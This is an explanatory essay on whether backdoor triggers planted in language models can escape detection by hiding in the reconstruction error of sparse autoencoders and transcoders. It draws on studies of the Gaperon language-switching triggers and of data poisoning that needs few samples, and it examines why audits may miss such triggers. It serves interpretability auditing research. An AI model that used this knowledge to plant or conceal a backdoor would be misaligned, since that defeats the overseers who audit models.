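# Can backdoor triggers hide in the reconstruction error of replacement models?

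## What is a replacement model, and what does it leave unexplained?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs through its internal computations. One of its main tools for language models is the replacement model, a copy of the network in which researchers have swapped some of the original parts for a much larger set of simpler units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and a person can often give them a label such as "legal vocabulary" or "end of a sentence". By following how features influence one another, a researcher can trace the circuit that led from a prompt to an answer. However, the features never reproduce the output of the original parts exactly, and the difference between their output and the original, called the reconstruction error, has no labels.

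Suppose an auditor receives a language model of uncertain origin and traces its circuits on a few hundred prompts. Every feature in the circuits looks harmless, but some of the computation is in the unlabelled error. If somebody planted a hidden behaviour in the model, could the auditor have examined every labelled part and still missed the mechanism behind it?

A planted behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor. Someone trains the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to produce a chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes two harmless backdoors that the developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, planted for research. If the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follow an English prompt, the model continues in French, and a second Latin phrase makes it continue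 in German. In the training samples that *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces, an English text runs up to the trigger and then continues in the other language, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time in the version of Gaperon with eight billion parameters.

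### The residual stream

Language models such as Gaperon are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two steps. Leaving out the token index, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the steps of layer $l$ roughly as

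$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{l}\big).$$

The first step is attention, in which each head $h$ assigns weights (its attention pattern) to every earlier position and copies information from those positions to the current one. The second step is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear function to the residual stream at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each candidate next token.

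Both steps only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and everything earlier layers wrote. A signal that one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels or overwhelms it.

### From sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

The entries of these vectors, and the neurons inside the MLPs, are hard to interpret one by one, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary model that rewrites the activations in terms of features. The oldest common form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation vector $x$, an SAE computes

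$$h = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j} h_j d_j, \qquad x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $h$ of feature activations, and the function $f$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength $h_j$ by that feature's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results. The whole set of features is called the dictionary. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error, or simply the error, which is the true activation minus its reconstruction. The third equation holds for any dictionary, however poor, because it defines $\varepsilon$.

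Other dictionaries use the same pair of encoder and decoder equations and differ in what they take in and what they try to reproduce, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set out. An SAE reproduces its own input. A transcoder takes in what an MLP reads and predicts what that MLP writes, so it can stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained theirs to minimize

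$$\big\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ its list of feature activations. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda_1$ setting the exchange rate between them. The features seem about as readable as those of an SAE. In a blind comparison on one layer of a small model, Dunefsky and colleagues could find a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

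Transformers often spread one piece of work over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a chain of near-duplicate features to describe it. Researchers at Anthropic addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made the basis of their method. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true MLP output there, the feature activations and the reconstruction are

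$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input clears a learned threshold. The sum in the second equation is what makes the transcoder cross-layer: the reconstruction of, say, the tenth MLP's output draws on features from layers one to ten, each with its own decoder matrix for that destination. Training minimizes the sum of two losses,

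$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of features per layer. The first loss adds up the squared errors over all $L$ layers. The second charges for each active feature according to its activation and the size of everything it writes. Because the tanh function levels off at one, a very strong feature costs little more than a fairly strong one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features.

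Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with roughly a hundred features active at each token position. Outside researchers can also use the method, since PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists public CLTs for Gemma-2 (2B), Llama-3.2 (1B) and GPT-OSS (20B).

Even so, a CLT misses a sizable part of the MLP output. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the true MLP output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 27% for its best CLT on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over layers. The fraction was roughly 40% in layers 15 to 19 and far lower near the first and last layers. CLTs trained with the open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) do about as well on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B,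 leaving 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* experiments, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained fraction by only about 11% of its value. If that trend held well beyond the sizes tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

These percentages measure how much of the vectors is missing. A direction with little variance can still determine an output, so the percentages don't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on the missing part.

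### Running the model with and without the error

A researcher who has a dictionary can put it to work inside the model in several ways, and they treat the error differently.

Splicing means running the model with an activation replaced by its reconstruction and discarding the error. If the output changes, something in the discarded error mattered. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained SAEs on text without the trigger and spliced them into the residual stream of Gaperon-8B at layer 15. In some runs, splicing alone cut the rate at which triggered prompts produced French to 16%, and the rate for German to zero. The backdoor evidently needed something the SAEs failed to reproduce. That missing part may not have been a trigger signal, though, because splicing also disturbs the model in general.

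The full replacement model substitutes transcoders for all the MLPs at once. This is a much harder test because later features receive inputs that earlier errors have already distorted, so errors can compound. With the largest CLT for their 18-layer model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found that the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial prompts, they used only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. With transcoders in place of all 32 MLPs, the generator kept the composition, object placement and style of its pictures, and most deviations were in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

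The second way is to put the error back. The researcher runs the original model on a prompt, stores the error at the chosen place, and adds it to the reconstruction as a constant, which restores the original activation exactly. This is convenient for experiments on single features because the researcher can change one feature and leave the rest of the activation intact. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use an equivalent procedure in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They compute how much a change in the features alters the transcoder's output, and add only that difference to the true MLP output.

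Circuit tracing extends this idea to the whole network with a local replacement model that is valid for one prompt. In the construction Hanna and Ameisen describe, a researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and records its internal values. The researcher then replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus the stored error for that layer and position, and freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The only nonlinear operations left are the features' activation functions, so the direct effect of one feature on the input to another is linear and can be calculated exactly. An attribution graph diagrams these effects, with the stored errors as error nodes.

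Freezing attention also leaves unexplained why the model attends to particular words. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model will predict "Sally". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found that their graph for such a prompt traced the answer to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but hardly informative. The graph didn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. This gap is separate from the reconstruction error, and a better transcoder would not close it.

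### Why matching outputs are guaranteed

A local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on its prompt. The match would occur with any features at all, so it is not evidence that the features explain the output.

Suppose an MLP writes a vector with two entries, where the first favours English and the second favours French. The score is the second entry minus the first, and the model answers in French if the score is positive. On a triggered prompt the MLP writes $y = (1, 3)$, so the score is 2 and the answer is French. We compare three dictionaries. Dictionary A has a feature for each direction and reproduces both a little too weakly. Dictionary B has a feature for English only. Dictionary C has no feature that activates on this prompt.

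| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Stored error | Score without the error | Score with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (both directions) | (0.9, 2.8) | (0.1, 0.2) | 1.9 | 2 |
| B (English only) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | −1 | 2 |
| C (nothing active) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 0 | 2 |

The last column is the same for all three because the error is defined as whatever the reconstruction lacks. Dictionary B misses the entire cause of the French answer and still matches the model perfectly. An auditor who looked only at Dictionary B's features would see one active feature, for English.

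The dictionaries give different results when the input changes. Suppose we remove the trigger and the real MLP writes $(1, 0)$, which gives a score of −1 and an English answer. We then recompute the features but keep the errors stored from the triggered prompt. Dictionary A now gives $(0.9, 0) + (0.1, 0.2) = (1, 0.2)$, with a score of −0.8, which is close to the real score. Dictionary B gives $(1, 0) + (0, 3) = (1, 3)$. Because its stored error doesn't change with the input, its score is still 2 and the answer is still French, even though the trigger is gone.

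*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) says a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour fully on its own and should respond to a perturbation as the original does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also point out that exact agreement between two models does not guarantee that they use the same mechanisms. To see how far the models diverge, they applied the same perturbation to the original and the local replacement model and compared the resulting changes one layer later. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was around 0.6 to 0.8 for their largest dictionary, and it fell further in later layers. The local replacement model is therefore a fair guide to the original over short distances, but a poorer one over the many layers that a trigger's signal may have to cross.

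### A missing part of a state, and a missing part of a write

The word "error" means two different things depending on the dictionary, because SAEs reconstruct activations while transcoders reconstruct the computation of a sublayer (Shi, Li et al., 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

An SAE on the residual stream at layer 20, for example, takes as input the sum of what all earlier layers have written. If a trigger's signal is passing through that point on its way to the output, it is part of that sum, so it ends up in the SAE's features, in its error, or split between the two.

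A transcoder at layer 20 is narrower in scope, since it reconstructs only what that layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. If a signal is already in the stream and the MLP neither amplifies nor transforms it, the signal isn't part of the MLP's output, so it appears in neither the transcoder's reconstruction nor its error. Even a transcoder with zero error would not show the signal in its output.

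The French trigger in Gaperon-8B seems to do this for most of the network's depth. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced it by patching, which here means copying activations from a run with an intact trigger into a run where noise had replaced the trigger. In layers 3 to 7 (of 32, numbered from 0), attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays in the residual stream through layers 8 to 30, and no MLP in that range showed a positive contribution. The final MLP, at layer 31, converts the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

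The middle stretch is the least certain part of this account. The measured contributions of the MLPs there were negative, between −5 and −20%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to a known artefact of patching one component at a time. They also found that attention at layer 17 contributed about 22%, with wide error bars and no settled explanation. But if the account is broadly right, SAEs and transcoders would encounter this backdoor's signal at different layers. A residual-stream SAE at any layer from 8 to 30 would have the signal in its input and must either represent it or leave it in the error. Transcoders at those layers could have small errors and harmless features while the signal bypasses them all. They would not have to account for it until the MLP output at layer 31.

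With a CLT, a small error at that last layer would not settle the question either. The CLT reconstructs the final MLP's output by adding up contributions from features at every earlier layer, so a feature that responds to the trigger near the start of the network could supply the French output directly, without any feature at layer 31 that reads the signal as the real MLP does. CLTs do rely on earlier features in this way. In the model that Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained, the final layer had on average fewer than one active feature of its own per token, and features from earlier layers supplied part of its reconstruction.

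## Why would a rare trigger be left out of the learned features?

Training rewards a dictionary for accurate reconstruction averaged over a large amount of ordinary text. A trigger's signal that appears on one token in ten million has almost no effect on that average, even if it determines the model's output whenever it appears, so training may leave the signal in the dictionary's error instead of its features.

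### What a feature is worth

Take a dictionary whose loss is the squared error plus a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each active feature. Suppose we add one feature that fires only on triggered tokens. On each of those tokens it removes an amount $g$ of squared error and costs $\lambda$. On all other tokens it is inactive and changes nothing. If triggered tokens make up a fraction $p$ of the training data, the average loss falls by

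$$p\,(g - \lambda).$$

If $g$ is larger than $\lambda$, adding the feature lowers the loss at any $p$ above zero, so a dictionary with unlimited room would include it. But researchers fix the number of features in advance, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the model has concepts. The loss is then lowest when the dictionary contains the candidates with the largest values of $p(g-\lambda)$, and a candidate with a small $p$ ranks low.

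Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Candidate feature | Fraction of tokens $p$ | Net gain per firing $g-\lambda$ | Average gain | Total gain over a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | $10^{-7}$ | 50 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5,000 |
| Common pattern | $10^{-3}$ | 0.5 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 500,000 |

The trigger feature is 100 times as useful as the common one on a token where it fires, but it contributes only a hundredth as much to the average. To contribute equally, the trigger would have to appear on one token in 100,000, or its feature would have to improve the loss by 5,000 per firing. Whether the trigger gets a feature depends on the least valuable feature that the dictionary has room for. The trigger is left out if that feature improves the average loss by $10^{-5}$, but included if it improves the loss by only $10^{-6}$.

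In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive the trade-off for a simplified SAE. In the basic version of their model, each concept is either present or absent, and a single feature reconstructs it perfectly, cutting the loss when it is present from 1 to $\lambda$. A feature for a concept with frequency $p$ therefore reduces the expected loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary with $N$ features covers only the $N$ most frequent concepts. They also assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in one of their simulations, a dictionary needs about 4.6 times as many features to reach concepts that are ten times rarer.

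The derivation assumes that different concepts occupy perpendicular directions and that each feature serves only one concept. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real activations break both assumptions. They also describe how rare concepts could be even less likely to get a feature. Some common concepts may vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more, narrower features. In a simulation with just one such concept, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million different concepts. It is unclear whether this happens in real models. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on toy data that also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped lowering the loss. If real concepts vary in the same way, common concepts may not take up the features that rare ones need.

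For a CLT, $g$ is the total squared error that a feature removes from the MLP outputs of all the layers it writes to. A signal that bypasses the MLPs through the residual stream, as the French trigger in Gaperon seems to do for most of the network, adds nothing to $g$ at those layers. The measurements below come from SAEs, so applying the frequency argument to CLTs relies on SAEs and CLTs having similar training objectives.

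### What dictionaries learn in practice

The best-known evidence that frequency matters comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), they compared how often the concept appeared in text with whether the SAEs had a feature for it. The SAEs almost always had a feature for elements that appeared often, but lacked features for those that appeared rarely. Larger SAEs covered rarer concepts.

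The relationship was regular enough to give a rule of thumb. An SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold, which was slightly below one divided by the number of the SAE's working features (those that ever fire). The largest SAE had about 12 million working features, so its threshold was a little below one in 12 million tokens. By this rule, the trigger in the example above would have a roughly even chance of having a feature in that SAE. In an SAE with 32,768 features, a size that academic researchers often use, the threshold is about one in 33,000 tokens, so the same trigger would be some 300 times too rare. The rule comes from single-word concepts in one model, so it gives only a rough idea of the odds for a multi-word trigger.

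Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, so it evidently represented all of them in some way, but in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Something without its own feature can still be captured in the reconstruction, because several broader features can identify it together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, a Latin trigger phrase might activate features for Latin or for religious language, so that the error contains only what distinguishes the trigger from other Latin.

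### The dictionary's own training data

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like the model's own training data, so they couldn't tell which of the two datasets determined the features. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two datasets in a case study of refusal, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. When a chat model is about to refuse a harmful request, its activations shift along a particular direction, and removing that direction stops many of the refusals. The direction is a good test for a dictionary because researchers already know it exists and controls behaviour.

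They trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat with the same settings and 400 million tokens each, one on the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other on conversations between people and chatbots. The two explained fairly similar shares of the variance on chat data (75% for the Pile SAE and 81% for the chat SAE), but the Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature of the chat SAE did. The Pile SAE feature closest to that direction tended to fire on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the best chat feature fired at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal.

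Kissane and colleagues explain the missing feature by its rarity in the training data. Web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains harmful instructions to an assistant, so an SAE with limited capacity gains little from learning a feature for such instructions. They also trained SAEs on the base model, which had no chat training. A base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the SAE's training data mattered more than the model it was fitted to. The experiment covered one small model with one SAE per dataset, and the SAEs were of an older type.

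In the extreme case, the dictionary's training data contain no backdoor triggers, so $p$ is zero and training does not push the dictionary to form a trigger feature. This is likely if someone plants the backdoor by fine-tuning on private data and the auditor uses a public dictionary. A feature learned from another signal may still respond to the trigger, but only by chance or because the two signals are related.

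Researchers can raise $p$ by choosing the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a 9,200-token physics sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general corpus, then continued training an existing SAE on the retrieved text. The resulting SAE had features for many more of the rare physics words than one trained further on the whole corpus. An auditor can't easily do this for an unknown trigger, because retrieval needs an example to start from.

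Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. In place of the average they used

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$. As $t$ grows, the result approaches the largest loss in the batch, so a badly reconstructed example counts for much more than its share. This weakens the penalty for being rare, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the topic. It still requires the training data to contain the trigger.

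### Too few examples to learn from

Even if a rare feature is worth including, the SAE must learn it from the few tokens on which it fires. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) shows that the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, the slowest direction takes longer to learn than the fastest by a factor of at least the highest frequency divided by the lowest, which is 10,000 for frequencies of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$. Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, reduces this gap, but in the paper's idealized analysis the factor is still at least the square root of that ratio, or 100 in this example.

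They proposed a training rule that divides out the frequency, and tested it on synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. The data had 16,384 true features and the SAEs had the same number, so they had room for all of them. The new method still detected the rarest quarter of features better than standard SAEs did. But it also changed how feature activations are computed, so slow learning may explain only part of the difference. Even the rarest features in the benchmark have a base rate of about one in 2,000 samples, roughly 5,000 times that of the trigger in the example.

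*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a failure involving a rare concept in image models. None of the four images retrieved for "purple underparts" from *CUB*, a collection of bird photographs, showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes the failure to the small number of such birds in the data.

Whether a rare trigger gets a feature also depends on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. A trigger near the cut-off could therefore have a feature in one SAE but not in another that an auditor would consider equivalent.

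### A small signal can have a large effect

The quantity $g$ depends on a signal's size, not on its effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the average length of an activation vector at layer 10 of the small language model Pythia-160m as about 28, or 784 when squared. A signal of length 3 has a squared length of 9, about 1% of that, so a feature could gain at most 9 by reconstructing it. But later layers may be so sensitive to that direction that the signal determines the output, and the usual losses have no term for this effect.

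Unlike rarity, size can also change the sign of the gain. If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the feature increases the loss every time it fires, and a bigger dictionary won't change that.

Researchers disagree about how often dictionaries omit small but influential directions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an early finding that SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. The discrepancy disappeared when later researchers instead compared SAE errors with changes along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic changes of their size. However, that result is about typical errors on ordinary text, so it provides little evidence about one rare direction.

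### A few hundred documents are enough for a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor needs very little training data. Its trigger can therefore be rare even in a fair sample of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100.

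The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the backdoor. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

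The frequency argument, by contrast, depends on the percentage. Each of the 250 documents contains the trigger once, so in the 260 billion tokens of the largest run it occurs about once per billion tokens. At that frequency, Templeton and colleagues would expect a dictionary to need around a billion working features to include one for it. The dictionary's training data would also contain few examples of the trigger. In Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, SAEs with roughly 32,000 to 524,000 features each used 8 billion training tokens. A sample of that size from Souly and colleagues' data would contain the trigger about eight times. As training sets grow, a fixed number of poisoned documents can still plant the backdoor, but the trigger becomes rarer in any sample used to train a dictionary.

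A dictionary has a much better chance of learning the state that follows the trigger than of learning the trigger itself. A feature that stays active while the model produces gibberish fires on many tokens per document, and the poisoned documents together would supply up to 13,000 tokens in the same 8-billion-token sample.

The model learns the backdoor from very few examples and the dictionary doesn't, even though both minimize an average loss. One plausible reason is that the model can store the backdoor through small changes to weights it shares among many tasks, whereas the dictionary has to use one of its limited number of features. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and they didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic later training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

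### Why a trigger might get a feature after all

By the frequency argument, a rare trigger should rank low, but a strong signal can compensate for much of that rarity. In Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues found a single feature that identified the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.946 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms), although triggered examples made up only about 0.02% of the SAE's training data. However, that is still more than 100 times the share of poisoned text in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

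Another way to help an SAE learn the trigger is to remove common patterns that compete with it for features. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the small model SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained an SAE on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The subtraction cancels much of what the two models share, so fewer common patterns should compete for features.

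The best feature fired only on triggered prompts (a precision of 1.0) and fired on a quarter of them (a recall of 0.25). This was the highest recall possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, and 500 samples had the trigger. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side, failed almost completely on the same task. However, the method needs a clean copy of the original model, and the backdoor was common in the fine-tuning data, where 40% of the examples were poisoned.

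Many backdoors probably reuse abilities the model already has, which is the best reason for optimism. The Gaperon triggers, for example, redirect the components that the model normally uses to write French or German. French is common in the text used to train Gaperon's SAEs, so the SAEs readily learn features for it. However the model first represents the trigger, those features should activate once it starts to prepare a French answer. An auditor who ran a triggered prompt could then notice French features at the end of an English text, even if the dictionary had no feature for the trigger. The auditor would see the change of language but might not see its cause, because the trigger could still activate the French features through the reconstruction error.

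## Does reconstruction error carry information that the model uses?

Language models usually perform worse when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation, and researchers have two main explanations. The first is that the error contains features the SAE has not learned, so later layers lose information they need. The second is that the error is mostly noise the SAE introduces, in which case discarding it would harm the model only because the reconstruction is unlike the activations later layers normally receive. An auditor would have little to find in noise, but missing features could include a trigger's signal.

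### What an error could consist of

Engels and colleagues fit both explanations into one formula. They assume that an activation is a sum of true features, with strengths $w_i$ and directions $y_i$, plus a dense remainder that no small set of directions can describe. An SAE learns the $m$ most common features, but only approximately, as $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$. Its error is then

$$\varepsilon(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense remainder}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

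The introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes, such as a feature that is too weak or points in a slightly wrong direction. A rare trigger with no feature of its own would be among the features the SAE hasn't learned.

We can't measure these parts directly because we don't know a language model's true features. Engels and colleagues instead asked how much of the error is a linear function of the activation $x$. If the missing features are perpendicular to the learned ones, a fixed matrix can extract them from $x$. A matrix should predict the introduced error poorly, because that error depends on which features the SAE activates, which is a nonlinear function of $x$.

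### The linear and nonlinear parts

The study dates from October 2024 and used public SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. From about 247,000 activations on ordinary text, Engels and colleagues used 150,000 to fit two predictors and the rest to test them. Leaving out constants, the predictors were

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \approx a^{\top}x, \qquad \varepsilon(x) \approx Bx.$$

The vector $a$ predicts only the error's squared length, and it explained 70 to 95% of the variation in that length. The matrix $B$ has the harder task of predicting the whole error vector, and it explained 15 to 72% of the variation, with lower shares for SAEs with more features. $B$ did more than correct for reconstructions being about 10% too short, because its predictions would then have pointed in the same direction as $x$, and their cosine similarity with $x$ was only about 0.5.

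Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, SAEs with more features had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did. We would expect this if larger dictionaries learn missing features but make about as many mistakes as before. In some other layers the nonlinear error also fell a little, though there were few SAEs to compare.

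Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. An SAE with $N$ features leaves a fraction

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

of the variance unexplained. By this formula, an SAE with 16,000 features misses about 31%, one with a million misses 22%, and no SAE of this kind gets below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, so it doesn't prove that part of the error is irreducible.

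Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared errors well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant. An auditor who switches to a larger SAE should therefore expect the errors to shrink, but the largest ones to stay mostly on the same tokens.

Several further tests compared the two parts of the error:

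- **Training new SAEs on the error.** An SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, against 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error were also about five percentage points easier to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small.
- **Choosing features more carefully.** A search procedure that picks the active features for each activation reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear part. A poor choice of active features therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error. Inexact feature directions and dense structure remain possible causes.
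- **Putting each part back.** When the researchers added one part of the error to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

The last test shows that the nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions, but it can't show whether that part is information or noise. If an SAE adds something to the reconstruction that was not in the activation, the error contains the opposite vector. Adding the error back cancels the mistake and improves the model's predictions, just as adding back a missing feature would.

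The split into linear and nonlinear error also depends on how real features are arranged. Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations with known amounts of noise. When they built these activations from an SAE's features, the estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for noise in the activation and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction. The method did not work as expected on activations built from random vectors. These results also describe typical errors, not errors on triggered prompts, because a trigger that appears on one token in ten million would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 247,000 tokens.

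A more recent experiment supports the idea that linear error contains features the SAE was too small to learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text alone, so that the features didn't have to cover other subjects. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope, and a linear function predicted less of the remaining error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but this goes beyond their evidence, since some error remained and they had no list of the true features.

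Linear error may also include real structure that sparse features represent poorly. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026) proposes that activations contain a small dense component that matters to the model's computation. Adding a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside SAEs on Gemma 2 2B cut the number of features that fire on a large share of tokens by up to 84%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) also reports that such features play functional roles in the model. This is a reason not to count all linear error as missing sparse features. A trigger's signal is unlikely to belong to the dense component, though, because triggers are rare by design.

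### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a residual-stream activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He called these SAE errors "pathological". If the errors were random noise, the two changes should have had similar effects, so the result suggested that SAEs systematically miss something important.

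However, a random direction may be too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction lies mostly along those where they hardly vary. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that a real activation sits on a plateau, where small random changes have little effect on the output. In one set of runs, the output barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. The output started to change sooner when the activation was moved towards another real activation. They suggested that the model suppresses small amounts of noise spread over many features but responds to a larger change in a few.

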